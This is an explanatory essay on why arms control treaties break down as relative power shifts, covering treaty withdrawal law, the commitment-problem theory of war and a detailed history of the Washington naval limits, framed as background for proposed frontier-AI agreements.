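# Why arms control treaties collapse when the balance of power shifts, and what this means for AI agreements

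## How do arms control treaties bind states, and how do they end?

Arms control means agreed limits on weapons, or agreed inspection of them, between states that may become enemies. Great powers have negotiated such limits for about a century, on battleships after the First World War and on nuclear missiles and missile defences from the 1970s on. Most of the famous treaties have since ended. Each fixed its limits on a single date, while its signatories' wealth, technology and aims kept changing, and scholars disagree about how many of the treaties ended for this reason. Several researchers now propose treaties to limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time, and look to the older agreements for models. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed the exit terms of past agreements, from the naval treaty of 1922 to the Paris climate agreement,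 before recommending any.

### What the limits cover and what inspection adds

A treaty can limit weapons by number, ratio, type or place. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan could keep six tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for every ten that Britain or the United States kept. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres but allowed similar missiles on ships and aircraft. The Washington treaty also restricted where its parties could fortify bases in the Pacific, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 let each superpower defend only two sites, later one, against long-range missiles.

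*The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three aims states have in signing: to shrink arsenals and weaken the interest groups behind them (disarmament), to remove weapons that reward striking first (stability), and to hold a dangerous rival below their own strength (advantage). One treaty often serves several of these aims. The limits on Pacific bases made it harder for either side to attack across the ocean, while the ten-to-six ratio kept Japan behind. A state accepts the lower number based on its estimate of what it could win without a treaty, and that estimate can change.

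Verification is how the parties check that the others are keeping to the limits. Under the ABM Treaty, each side relied on its own satellites and other remote sensors. Later treaties added data exchanges and on-site inspections. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 provided only for inspection, by letting members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory.

Verification guards mainly against breakout, a rapid move, secret or open, from permitted levels to a militarily useful advantage. Inspectors cannot prevent a breakout, but they can report it while the other parties still have time to respond, and a state that trusts the reports has less reason to prepare its own breakout as insurance. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos coded a random sample of treaties and found that states make more effort to monitor agreements on weapons than those on other security matters. *(Re)discovering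 the continent*, the opening chapter of her book on treaty design, reports that 63 per cent of disarmament agreements give an intergovernmental organisation a formal role in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. Under the American–Soviet treaties, the two parties monitored each other instead.

### Why no one enforces the treaties

No court or police force enforces arms control treaties. *The Parched Earth of Cooperation* (Druzin, 2016), a study of environmental treaties, quotes the theorist Kenneth Waltz's description of world politics: "none is entitled to command; none is required to obey". The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only when the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions, but the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto them.

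A great power keeps an arms control treaty for as long as doing so looks better than the alternatives. Limits save it money and constrain its rival, and if it builds forbidden missiles, it frees its rival to build them too. When the United States announced on 1 February 2019 that it would leave the INF Treaty, Russia took the equivalent step the next day, as Forss recounts in *The breakdown of nuclear arms control and its implications*.

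Treaty texts seldom specify how violations will be punished. Koremenos (2014) notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons, contains no punishment clause, while the coffee agreements of the same decade set out punishments in great detail. She argues that negotiators deliberately leave such clauses out and keep the threat of punishment implicit.

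The effect of withdrawal on a state's reputation is harder to judge. Averell Schmidt, using data on all treaties registered with the United Nations, finds that when a state quits a treaty, the remaining members ratify fewer agreements with it afterwards. Ahlström's *Withdrawal from arms control treaties* examined two cases in detail, the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the North Korean withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, and found no negative consequences for either state. Both findings can be right. Having fewer agreements in later years does harm a state, but the harm is slow and diffuse, and a government that believes its security is at stake will probably accept it.

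### The ways a treaty ends

Some treaties expire. New START had a ten-year term that could be extended by at most five years. The parties used the full extension, and the treaty lapsed in February 2026. A treaty can also end when a later one replaces it, as New START replaced a 2002 treaty between the United States and Russia.

A party that wants to leave a treaty early can use its withdrawal clause, which says how, and with how much notice, a party may lawfully leave. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) explains that a withdrawal ends a treaty between two parties but normally leaves the remaining parties to a larger treaty bound to each other. This is why the Open Skies Treaty survived the exit of both the United States and Russia.

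A state that suspends a treaty stops performing some or all of its duties without leaving. Russia announced on 21 February 2023 that it was suspending New START, as the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI reported the next day. When a state violates a treaty secretly, the treaty remains formally in force but no longer restrains it. Both Germany and Japan cheated on their limits in this way between the world wars. A state can also repudiate its obligations openly, as Germany did in March 1935 when it announced that it would rebuild a conscript army. The Treaty of Versailles forbade such an army, and none of its articles allowed Germany to withdraw from the limits.

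These endings overlap. The United States lawfully withdrew from the INF Treaty, but it justified leaving by accusing Russia of secretly violating it. How a treaty legally ended is therefore weak evidence of why it ended.

States sometimes withdraw lawfully from treaties, but not often. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, but only 191 of the treaties, or 3.5 per cent, had ever lost a member that way. A few agreements had gone badly wrong and lost many members. Finke noticed that none of the treaties in that survey names a condition, such as the achievement of its goal, that would end the whole agreement. They mostly set rules for a party that wants to leave early.

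### What the Vienna Convention allows

When a treaty does not address a question, the general law of treaties applies. States wrote those rules down in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO 1980). The convention does not apply to treaties that predate it, and the United States signed but never ratified it. Lawyers still use it as the best statement of custom, the practice that states accept as binding, though Helfer considers it an open question whether some of its exit rules are custom.

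Under Article 54, a treaty may end or a party may withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent.

Under Article 56, a state may not withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless the parties evidently meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state that withdraws on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice. In 1963 Humphrey Waldock, one of the drafters, proposed listing the kinds of treaty that permit withdrawal and the kinds that do not, and he put disarmament treaties among those that continue indefinitely. His colleagues could not agree on the lists, so the final text compromises by referring to the "nature" of a treaty without defining it.

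Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may terminate the treaty or suspend all or part of it. A material breach is either a repudiation that the convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, such as a ban on a type of missile. A late report would hardly count. If a treaty has more than two parties, the others can end it only if they all agree, though a state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any innocent party may also suspend its own duties if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". That description fits arms limits well, because one state's hidden weapons threaten all the others.

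A state whose rival has grown stronger might try to leave a treaty under Article 62, on "fundamental change of circumstances", but its drafters deliberately made it hard to use. A state may not invoke a change of circumstances unless the change is fundamental, the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the extent of the duties still to be performed. A state also cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach, or use the article against a treaty that fixes a boundary.

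A shift in power fails most of these tests. Governments know when they sign that economies grow and weapons improve, so they can rarely call the change unforeseen. The last requirement is even harder to meet, because a shift in power does not change the extent of what a state owes. A state that promised to build no more than a certain number of ships owes the same thing after its rival's industry has doubled, even though the promise has become more dangerous to keep. The Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* describes the rule as well-established custom that states may invoke only in exceptional circumstances. Huysmans and Crombez (2016), in *Exit Clauses*, report that legal scholars are divided over whether it works in practice.

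Procedural rules further limit the use of both articles. A state that invokes breach or changed circumstances must notify the other parties, give its reasons and, except in special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If another party objects and a year of talks fails to settle the dispute, either side can start conciliation, which produces a non-binding recommendation. A state can also lose the right to invoke a breach if it learns of the breach but keeps treating the treaty as sound.

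### "Supreme interests" and the notice period

The Cold War treaties avoided most of this by including a withdrawal clause. Article XV of the ABM Treaty let a party withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had "jeopardized its supreme interests". The withdrawing party had to tell the other side what those events were. The NPT, the INF Treaty and New START contain nearly the same words.

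On paper, the withdrawal clause in arms control treaties is strict, because a state that leaves must cite extraordinary events that endanger it. Helfer notes that most withdrawal clauses in other fields require no reasons. But the leaving state itself decides whether the events are extraordinary and whether they endanger it. *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* cites the jurist Egon Schwelb for the view that each party interprets the clause for itself but must do so in good faith. That duty is real, but nobody enforces it. Ahlström judged that neither the United States, which left the ABM Treaty in 2002, nor North Korea, which left the NPT in 2003, gave persuasive reasons, and that having to give reasons restrained neither government. The United States left because its planned missile defences would have violated the ABM Treaty, and North Korea had already violated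 the NPT when it left.

Any practical restraint on withdrawal therefore comes from the notice period. All parties remain bound during this period, including the departing state, which also remains responsible for earlier breaches. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) gives the usual rationale, that a long wait reduces sudden opportunistic exits. In arms control, the wait also gives the other side time to build weapons. The Washington treaty required two years' notice and no reasons, at a time when a battleship took three years or more to complete. The ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties required six months' notice, and New START required three.

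A state can also use a withdrawal notice as a bargaining move, since it may revoke the notice before it takes effect. North Korea revoked its notice in 1993, ten years before it finally left the NPT. Global Issues' *The Crumbling Architecture of Arms Control* (2018) raised the possibility that the American announcement on the INF Treaty was a manoeuvre to win concessions from Russia, but it was not.

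The best figures for comparing these terms with ordinary practice come from *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), which found a withdrawal clause in 86 (60 per cent) of 142 agreements drawn at random from the United Nations treaty series. Human rights agreements nearly always had one. More than half of the security agreements did not, so the Cold War treaties provided for exit more freely than most agreements in their field. Helfer reports that notice periods of twelve or six months are the most common in treaties generally. Finke, who suggests four months for an AI treaty, places that figure at the 28th percentile of the 86, so roughly seven in ten require longer notice. New START's three months was shorter still. The comparison is loose because the 86 agreements come from every field, most agreements in the sample have only two parties, and a notice period that is ample for a fishing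 agreement may be far too short for a missile treaty.

### The treaties and their dates

| Treaty | Parties | What it limited | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles, disarmament clauses | Germany; Britain, France and other Allied powers | German army of 100,000 men; no tanks, submarines or air force | January 1920 – March 1935 | Secret violation, then open repudiation by Germany |
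| Washington Naval Treaty | Britain, United States, Japan, France, Italy | Capital ships, aircraft carriers, Pacific bases | August 1923 – December 1936 | Japanese notice of December 1934 |
| ABM Treaty | United States; Soviet Union, later Russia | Defences against long-range ballistic missiles | October 1972 – June 2002 | American withdrawal |
| INF Treaty | United States; Soviet Union, later Russia | Ground-launched missiles, 500–5,500 km | June 1988 – August 2019 | American withdrawal |
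| Open Skies Treaty | 34 states at its largest, including the United States and Russia | No weapons; provided for observation flights | From January 2002 | American withdrawal in 2020, Russian in 2021; continues among the rest |
| New START | United States, Russia | Deployed long-range nuclear warheads, missiles and bombers | February 2011 – February 2026 | Russian suspension in 2023, then expiry |

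## Why would a change in relative power break a treaty?

A power shift is a current or expected change in how much one state could win from another through an arms race or a war. It gives the parties to a treaty a reason to change its terms, but not obviously a reason to end it. The Washington treaty allowed Japan six tons of battleship for every ten American tons. Suppose Japan's shipyards had grown until they could support seven. The parties could have written the new ratio into the treaty. Each would then have had the fleet that a building race would have given it, without paying for the race.

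In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) put the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2 per cent of world output, and ask why governments so seldom negotiate their way to the same balance of power while spending less. Anyone who blames a treaty's collapse on shifting power must similarly explain why the parties did not simply revise it.

### The commitment problem

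The best-known answer comes from the theory of war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, starts from the fact that fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful settlement must leave both better off than a war would. This is true even when they cannot divide the thing in dispute, because they could award it by lottery, giving each side the same odds of winning as a war would, and avoid the destruction.

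Powell sees two broad explanations for why states with rational leaders fight. Leaders may misjudge each other because each side hides what it knows about its own strength and resolve. Or the states may face a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a party cannot bind itself to keep it once doing so is no longer in its interest. Powell thinks scholars had relied too heavily on hidden information. As the British learned more about Hitler's aims during the 1930s, war became more likely, because they concluded that they would rather fight him than satisfy him.

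Powell's mechanism needs four conditions. First, two states are dividing a stream of benefits over time, and neither can commit to a future division. Second, each can use force to lock in an expected share of the stream. Third, using force destroys some of the benefits. Fourth, the share each state could lock in changes over time. Powell also assumes that both states know all of this, so neither is bluffing or mistaken.

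Under these conditions, the state that is growing stronger has to make concessions to keep a rival that is still ahead from fighting. It can concede everything available today and promise more later, but both sides know it will then be strong enough to refuse. The rival won't believe a promise that would leave the growing state worse off than fighting would. If today's concessions and the believable later ones add up to less than the rival could seize now, the rival acts now. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, which Powell builds on, Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side is stronger, and need not expect an attack.

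Slow change is much less dangerous than fast change. Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the total to be divided minus what the two states could each secure by force. If the states are very patient, the declining state fights when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the rise in the growing state's chance of winning a war from one period to the next and *d* is the fraction of the benefits that a war would destroy. If a war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, the growing state's chance of winning must rise by more than 25 percentage points in one period for the declining state to fight. The same gain spread over many periods need not cause a breakdown.

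### A worked example

Suppose states A and B divide 100 in each of two periods, and A is in decline. If A acts now, either by fighting or by leaving a treaty and racing, it secures 80 in each period, or 160 in total. Acting uses up 30, which leaves A with 130.

If A waits, B can concede at most the whole 100 in the first period. In the second period A could still fight at a cost of 15, so B must leave A the share it could win then, minus 15, but has no reason to leave it more.

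If A's later share would be only 20 per cent, B will leave it 5 in the second period. Waiting is then worth at most 105, less than the 130 that acting is worth, so A acts. If the later share would be 60 per cent, B will leave it 45. Waiting is then worth up to 145, so a deal is possible, and B needs to concede only 85 in the first period to make A willing to wait. The threshold is a later share of 45 per cent, at which waiting is worth at most 130, the same as acting.

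When A's share is going to fall to 20 per cent, A acts even though both states know they would be better off with another outcome. Acting leaves B with at most 40, while a split of 75 to 25 in each period would give A 150 and B 50, which both prefer. But once the second period arrives, B can cut A's 75 to 5, leaving A with only 80 in all. The parties therefore cannot always rescue a treaty by revising it, because a state that has grown strong enough to demand one revision can demand another.

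The threshold depends on who sets the terms later. The example follows Fearon's order of bargaining, in which the rising state makes the demands in every period, even while it is weaker, and keeps all the savings from avoiding war. In Powell's model, the rising state can promise more, up to the point where it would do equally well by fighting. If B would also lose 15 by fighting in the second period, it could expect to win 80 − 15 = 65, so it could credibly leave A 35. Waiting would then be worth up to 135 to A, just enough for a deal, and the threshold would drop from 45 per cent to 15. A declining state can therefore tolerate a much larger shift if it expects to keep some bargaining power in later negotiations.

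### What the model leaves out

The model was built to explain wars, which can remove a rival for good, whereas leaving a treaty seldom does. A state that leaves a treaty to race against a faster-growing economy may only lose sooner. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that even for wars, the theory explains how fighting starts but not how it settles the problem, unless one side is wiped out. The objection is more serious for treaties, because the rival survives and is free to arm. Coe and Vaynman treat invasion, limited strikes, sanctions and counter-arming as equivalent, because in each case a state makes sacrifices to preserve its relative power. They seem right about the motive, but the gains from an arms race may not last nearly as long as those from winning a war.

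In the simplest version, power shifts for outside reasons such as economic growth. In arms control, the weapons being negotiated are themselves sources of power, so a higher quota makes a state stronger in the next round of talks. Powell discusses a model, also by Fearon, in which states bargain over assets that affect military power, such as the Golan Heights. The states never fight as long as each concession changes the military odds only a little, but a concession that makes the odds jump can cause a war. The jump must exceed the same threshold as before if the state making the concessions also has the upper hand in bargaining, but a jump of any size may be enough if the dissatisfied state has it. In this model, a few extra battleships seem like a small change, while permission to build a nationwide missile defence might be a jump.

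The model also treats each state as a single actor. Powell drops this assumption in a separate sketch, where the governing faction may prefer war to a settlement if victory would improve its chances of staying in office. This can happen even though the country as a whole would gain from the settlement and power has not shifted between the two states.

Peace can also break down without a shift in power. Staying armed costs money every year, and a state may decide that one war is cheaper than deterring its rival forever. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. Apparently he did not doubt that deterrence would work. Arms limits reduce this cost, so they may prevent this kind of breakdown even where they can do nothing about a power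 shift.

### Who has a reason to leave?

When power shifts, the rising state wants better terms. It can threaten to leave the treaty because it would now gain more from an arms race than from staying. In a single round of bargaining between well-informed states, this threat doesn't break the treaty, because the other side does better by conceding than by fighting. So if a rising state does leave, something must have prevented the concession.

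The other side may have doubted the rising state's strength. Fearon cites Russia, which refused to compromise with Japan before their war of 1904 because Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning, but the Japanese could not prove their strength without revealing how they planned to fight. The other side may also have feared that a concession would make the next demand harder to refuse, or the rising state may have asked for more than its power justified.

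A declining state may leave a treaty or attack while it is still ahead, even if the present terms suit it well, because it expects worse terms later. This is the pressure in the worked example. It depends on forecasts, so a government that wrongly expects a rapid decline has the same motive as one that is right.

A treaty limit may come to restrict a technological leader more than other states, because the leader alone could soon build what the treaty forbids. The leader may then want to end the limit rather than renegotiate it, even if it does not fear decline. Other limits suit the leader. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, recounts how Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, defended the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. He told the Senate that the ban could increase American superiority, because the United States was better at underground tests, which were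 still allowed. A leader's support for a treaty therefore depends on whether the treaty blocks the technology in which it leads.

Once one country pulls far ahead in AI, its rivals may be in the position of the declining state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies Powell's problem to a country on its way to a commanding lead, whose present promises may mean little once it has that lead.

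### Inspection that reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman ask why states so often refuse inspections, the obvious remedy for cheating on arms treaties. In their model, one state might arm and another wants to be sure that it does not. Inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating to deter it, but they must not learn so much else that their own government would rather use the knowledge in a war or an arms race than keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires more openness than this limit allows, no deal is possible.

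The minimum monitoring a treaty needs rises when a state could build the weapon quickly, when the weapon would greatly change the military balance, and when it looks like civilian equipment. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden bomb matters less to a state whose rival already has a hundred. The maximum monitoring a state will accept falls when it keeps other secrets near the weapons that inspectors examine.

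If inspections revealed whether a state was arming and nothing else, a deal would always be possible, no matter how tempting it was to cheat or how slowly the other side could respond. With perfect monitoring, a state that discovers a violation is no worse off than it would have been without a treaty, and until then both sides save the cost of arming.

Coe and Vaynman test the idea on cases that include the arms talks between the world wars. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so each navy could count its rivals' ships without inspectors, and the powers agreed to limit them. Armies and air forces were harder to judge, because conscription produced trained reserves and factories could switch from making airliners to making bombers. Inspection might have solved this, but the British resisted it. Their stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and they feared that if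 French inspectors saw this, France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

In the most striking case, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until shortly before the American invasion of 2003. There is strong evidence that Saddam Hussein feared the inspectors. The office that hid the programmes also protected him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if Iraq could have admitted inspectors without endangering Saddam, the two countries would have made a deal and avoided the war. That conclusion is harder to establish, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

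The argument is better at explaining why states sign so few arms treaties than why those treaties end. Coe and Vaynman attribute the end of the naval treaties to political change in Germany and Japan. But their reasoning also applies to collapse. New weapons may be easier to hide than the old ones, which raises the minimum level of openness. Or a party that has fallen behind may have more weaknesses to conceal, which lowers the maximum, and the power shift would then break the treaty by making inspection intolerable to that party.

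By their argument, inspection can help with Powell's problem when the feared shift would come from forbidden weapons, because inspectors can give warning and the threat of a response can deter the cheating. Inspectors can do nothing about a shift that would come from faster economic growth, which breaks no rule. Technology with both civilian and military uses falls awkwardly between these cases. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to curb the military competition without giving up the civilian benefits.

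Rivals don't need equal power to sign an arms control agreement. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman counts about 225 such agreements since 1713, some between evenly matched rivals and others between very unequal ones. Vaynman argues that uncertainty created by domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can create an opening for an agreement. If so, another domestic change might close that opening.

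### Treaties for stability and treaties for advantage

Officials in the same government may support a treaty for incompatible reasons. The historian John D. Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that these reasons come with different ideas of how long the treaty should last. Officials who want stability think the weapon itself is the danger. A missile that rewards striking first will be as dangerous in thirty years as it is today, so they see a limit on it as permanent and leaving as a mistake. Others see the rival as the danger and want an advantage over it, so they value a limit while it holds the rival back or buys time, and expect to abandon it when conditions change.

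A treaty can for decades satisfy both officials who seek advantage and officials who seek stability, because it gives them what they want at different times. When the Nixon administration negotiated the ABM Treaty, the officials who sought advantage insisted on a withdrawal clause, which the officials who sought stability and the Soviet delegates thought unnecessary. Maurer expects a treaty to last as long as it serves several purposes and adapts to new conditions. On this view, a withdrawal may be what some of the treaty's original supporters intended, and it can happen without a breach or crisis.

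Trachtenberg argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) that meaningful arms control is impossible because Russia and China want to change the status quo, and so do not want stability as Americans understand it. This claim is too strong since, according to Maurer, states with opposed aims can sign the same treaty if each expects a different benefit from it.

Cameron adds that the superpowers did share one large interest in the 1960s and early 1970s, in preserving a world that the two of them dominated. The test ban made it harder for West Germany to build a bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to keep the bomb from many other countries. This suggests that a shift in power could also end a treaty when the balance between the two signatories hardly changes, if a third state, bound by none of the limits, grows strong enough to make them look like a handicap.

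### What each account predicts

These explanations overlap, and almost any government that leaves a treaty will accuse someone of cheating. The order of events is better evidence than the official reasons: who first asked for new terms, what the others offered, whether the departing state was gaining or losing strength, and what it built after it left.

| Explanation | What should happen | What would count against it |
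|---|---|---|
| Commitment problem (Powell) | A declining state leaves or attacks while it is still ahead, because it expects a large and rapid loss | The departing state was growing stronger, or the expected shift was slow |
| A rising state wants better terms | It asks for revision, the others refuse, and it leaves | It never sought revision, or it refused terms that matched its new strength |
| A technological leader outgrows the limit | It leaves when it can soon use the forbidden technology, and its rivals want to keep the treaty | It had nothing to build, or the treaty did not restrict the field in which it led |
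| Inspection reveals too much (Coe and Vaynman) | The parties can no longer agree on inspections that are both reassuring and safe | Everyone could verify compliance to the end |
| Advantage runs out (Maurer) | Officials who valued the treaty as a way to hold back a rival turn against it | Those officials still supported it when it ended |
| Domestic politics | A new leader or faction leaves although the balance of power has not changed | Governments of opposing parties had all wanted to leave |
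| A third power rises | The parties complain about a state outside the treaty and then arm against it | They arm mainly against each other |

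## Why did the Washington naval limits collapse in the 1930s?

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later. The larger changes since 1922 were in who controlled naval policy in Tokyo and in what Japanese admirals thought the American Congress would pay for. Japanese industry was still nowhere near matching American industry. Japan's exit nonetheless resembled that of a rising state outgrowing its terms, because Japan had built nearly all the ships the treaties allowed and left after it was refused equality with Britain and the United States.

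### The bargain of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships or planning to. Japan's parliament had voted for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and Congress had approved the largest naval programme in American history. On 12 November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by naming 30 American, 23 British and 25 Japanese ships that should be scrapped or cancelled. Michael Krepon's *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) gives the tonnages Hughes proposed and those the three governments finally gave up. The quotas come from the treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

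| Tons | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes's proposal to scrap or cancel | 846,000 | 583,000 | 449,000 |
| Given up in the final deal | 771,000 | 591,000 | 415,000 |
| Quota for capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Quota for aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 |

The treaty set capital-ship quotas for the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, and allowed France and Italy 175,000 tons each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches, and with a few named exceptions the signatories could not start building one for ten years.

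Japanese naval planners had wanted 70 per cent of American tonnage. Oh (2025) explains in *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936* that they assumed an attacking fleet had to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the defending one. The American fleet would be 43 per cent stronger than Japan's if Japan had 70 per cent of its tonnage, but 67 per cent stronger if Japan had 60 per cent. On that assumption, the difference between the two ratios decided whether an American fleet that crossed the Pacific could expect to win.

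Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, accepted the lower ratio in return for a freeze on Pacific bases. Under Article XIX, the United States could not add fortifications or naval facilities in the Philippines or Guam, and Britain could not add them in Hong Kong. The freeze also covered Formosa and several other Japanese island groups, but not Hawaii or Singapore. A fleet far from its docks cannot fight at full strength, so the freeze offset much of Japan's disadvantage under the ratio. The historian Arthur Tiedemann, whom Krepon quotes, concluded that the treaty gave Japan "an unchallengeable control in East Asian waters".

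Nobody had calculated the ratio from what each country needed for its defence. Arthur Balfour, the chief British delegate, privately called it "a practical principle of easy application" (Hall, 1982, *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation, 1927-1936*). But it reflected how the governments expected an arms race to go. President Harding told a friendly journalist that the United States would build if the others refused to settle. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) quotes Kato Tomosaburo's view that it was "a foregone conclusion" that Japan could not compete. Japan probably got a better ratio from the treaty than it would have from racing, and it saved money too. Oh reports that armaments fell from 47.8 per cent of Japanese government spending in 1920 to 28.4 per cent in 1930.

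Article XXIII allowed any party to end the treaty with two years' notice, but not before 31 December 1936. One party's notice would end the treaty for all five, and they would then have to meet within a year. A party that wanted new terms could instead call a conference under Article XXI if it believed that a change of circumstances had affected its naval security.

### The race moves to cruisers

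The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build. Navies soon built cruisers close to the maximum, and the type became known as the "Washington cruiser". Japan declared the ships of its *Nachi* and *Atago* classes at 10,000 tons, and rival navies could count the ships but not measure their displacement. Hall notes that the ships reportedly displaced some 3,000 tons more than declared.

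In 1927 the three main naval powers met in Geneva to limit cruisers and other smaller warships. Britain wanted 70 cruisers, with a cap on their size, to guard its trade routes. The Americans wanted fewer and larger ones. The conference failed mainly because of this disagreement, and by 1929 the two countries were close to a cruiser race.

In London in 1930, the American senator David Reed and the Japanese ambassador Matsudaira Tsuneo worked out a compromise, which the historian Roger Dingman described for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2010. Japan would have 69.75 per cent of American tonnage in smaller warships overall, but little more than 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, which admirals on both sides thought essential in battle. The United States agreed not to finish its last heavy cruiser until 1938, and Japan got equality in submarines. France and Italy did not join in these new limits.

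For Japan this was a clear improvement on 1922, but part of it was temporary. Because of the American delay, Japan would have 72.2 per cent of American strength in heavy cruisers in 1935, and that ratio would fall as the remaining American ships entered service. The next conference was also due in 1935, so Japanese admirals would be negotiating when their position was about to get worse, even if everyone kept to the treaty.

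### The revolt in the Japanese navy

*The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) places the central conflict inside the Japanese navy, between officers of the Naval General Staff, who planned for war, and the leaders of the Navy Ministry, who had accepted the limits. Historians call the two camps the Fleet Faction and the Treaty Faction. Kato Tomosaburo, of the Treaty Faction, believed that Japan's security depended on trade, industry and good relations with the West as well as on ships. Vice Admiral Kato Kanji, who led the Fleet Faction and was no relation, had sworn at the Washington conference that "war with America starts today!" Kato Tomosaburo had the prestige to overrule him, but died in 1923.

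By 1930 Kato Kanji was chief of the Naval General Staff, and he insisted on 70 per cent of American strength in heavy cruisers. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi replied that refusing the London compromise could start a naval arms race that Japan would lose. Hamaguchi won, with help from the emperor and a promise of more money for the navy. Crowds at Tokyo Station cheered the returning delegates. Six weeks after the treaty's final approval, a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who died the following year.

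The civilians then lost control in stages. The depression of 1930–31 discredited the politicians who supported tight budgets and cooperation with the West. In September 1931 the Japanese army began its conquest of Manchuria, in north-eastern China, and Japan left the League of Nations after the League condemned the invasion. In May 1932 young naval officers and army cadets murdered Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi. The Fleet Faction used the fear of further violence to demand more authority for the naval staff. In 1933 and 1934 the navy minister, Osumi Mineo, forced out senior officers who had supported the London treaty, and new regulations gave the naval staff the final say over the size of the fleet.

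Hall records that in June 1934 every officer of captain's rank or above signed a petition to end the Washington treaty. The signatories warned that younger men might otherwise take "more hasty and less considered action". Public opinion had also turned by then, though the navy had contributed to the change. *Return to great power competition* finds that the navy lost control of the public debate after 1930, then tried from mid-1933 to regain it by speaking to the public directly.

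### American building and the demand for equality

At the end of 1933 Japan was only 600 tons below its limit under the London treaty, and the United States was 157,280 tons below its own. Hall judged that Japan had in effect reached equality with the United States by building what the treaty allowed while Congress did not.

President Roosevelt had already begun to close the gap. In July 1933 his administration funded 32 warships with money from an economic recovery law. In March 1934 he signed the Vinson–Trammell Act, which authorised 102 ships and 1,184 aircraft to bring the navy up to treaty strength by 1942. The act did not fund them, and it complied with the treaties. But Japan had almost no quota left to build in response. The ratio had done Japan little harm while Congress left the American quota unused. If Congress now used it, Japan would fall to 60–70 per cent of American strength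 in most kinds of ship, and the treaties would forbid it to catch up.

Japan's demands grew quickly. In December 1932 it proposed ratios of 11:8 in battleships and 12:10 in heavy cruisers, with equality in other types. By late 1933 its admirals were calling for equality in all types. When British, American and Japanese delegates met in London in October 1934, the Japanese proposed a "common upper limit", the same ceiling for every navy. They also wanted to abolish battleships, aircraft carriers and heavy cruisers, which they classed as offensive weapons, while classing submarines as defensive. An American fleet needed those surface ships to fight its way across the Pacific, and Japan could use submarines to stop it.

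The Americans offered to cut every navy by a fifth, or to keep the existing levels, but would not change the ratios. The British sought a compromise in which all the powers would recognise one another as equals, and each would then "voluntarily" announce a building programme that kept roughly to the old proportions. In November Tokyo rejected "nominal equality combined with a binding obligation to preserve existing ratios". Matsudaira, by now ambassador in London, could offer only his personal belief that Japan would choose not to build up to a common limit if granted one.

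The two sides may have disagreed less about actual fleet sizes than about principle. That summer a Japanese naval envoy, Captain Shimomura, had suggested that Japan might be satisfied with about its existing tonnage if the others conceded its right to build what it needed. He also warned that no delegate who accepted the old ratio could return to Japan and live. The Western powers wanted a binding promise, but Japan's leaders would not make one that committed them to a smaller navy. This was a commitment problem, though domestic politics had done much to create it.

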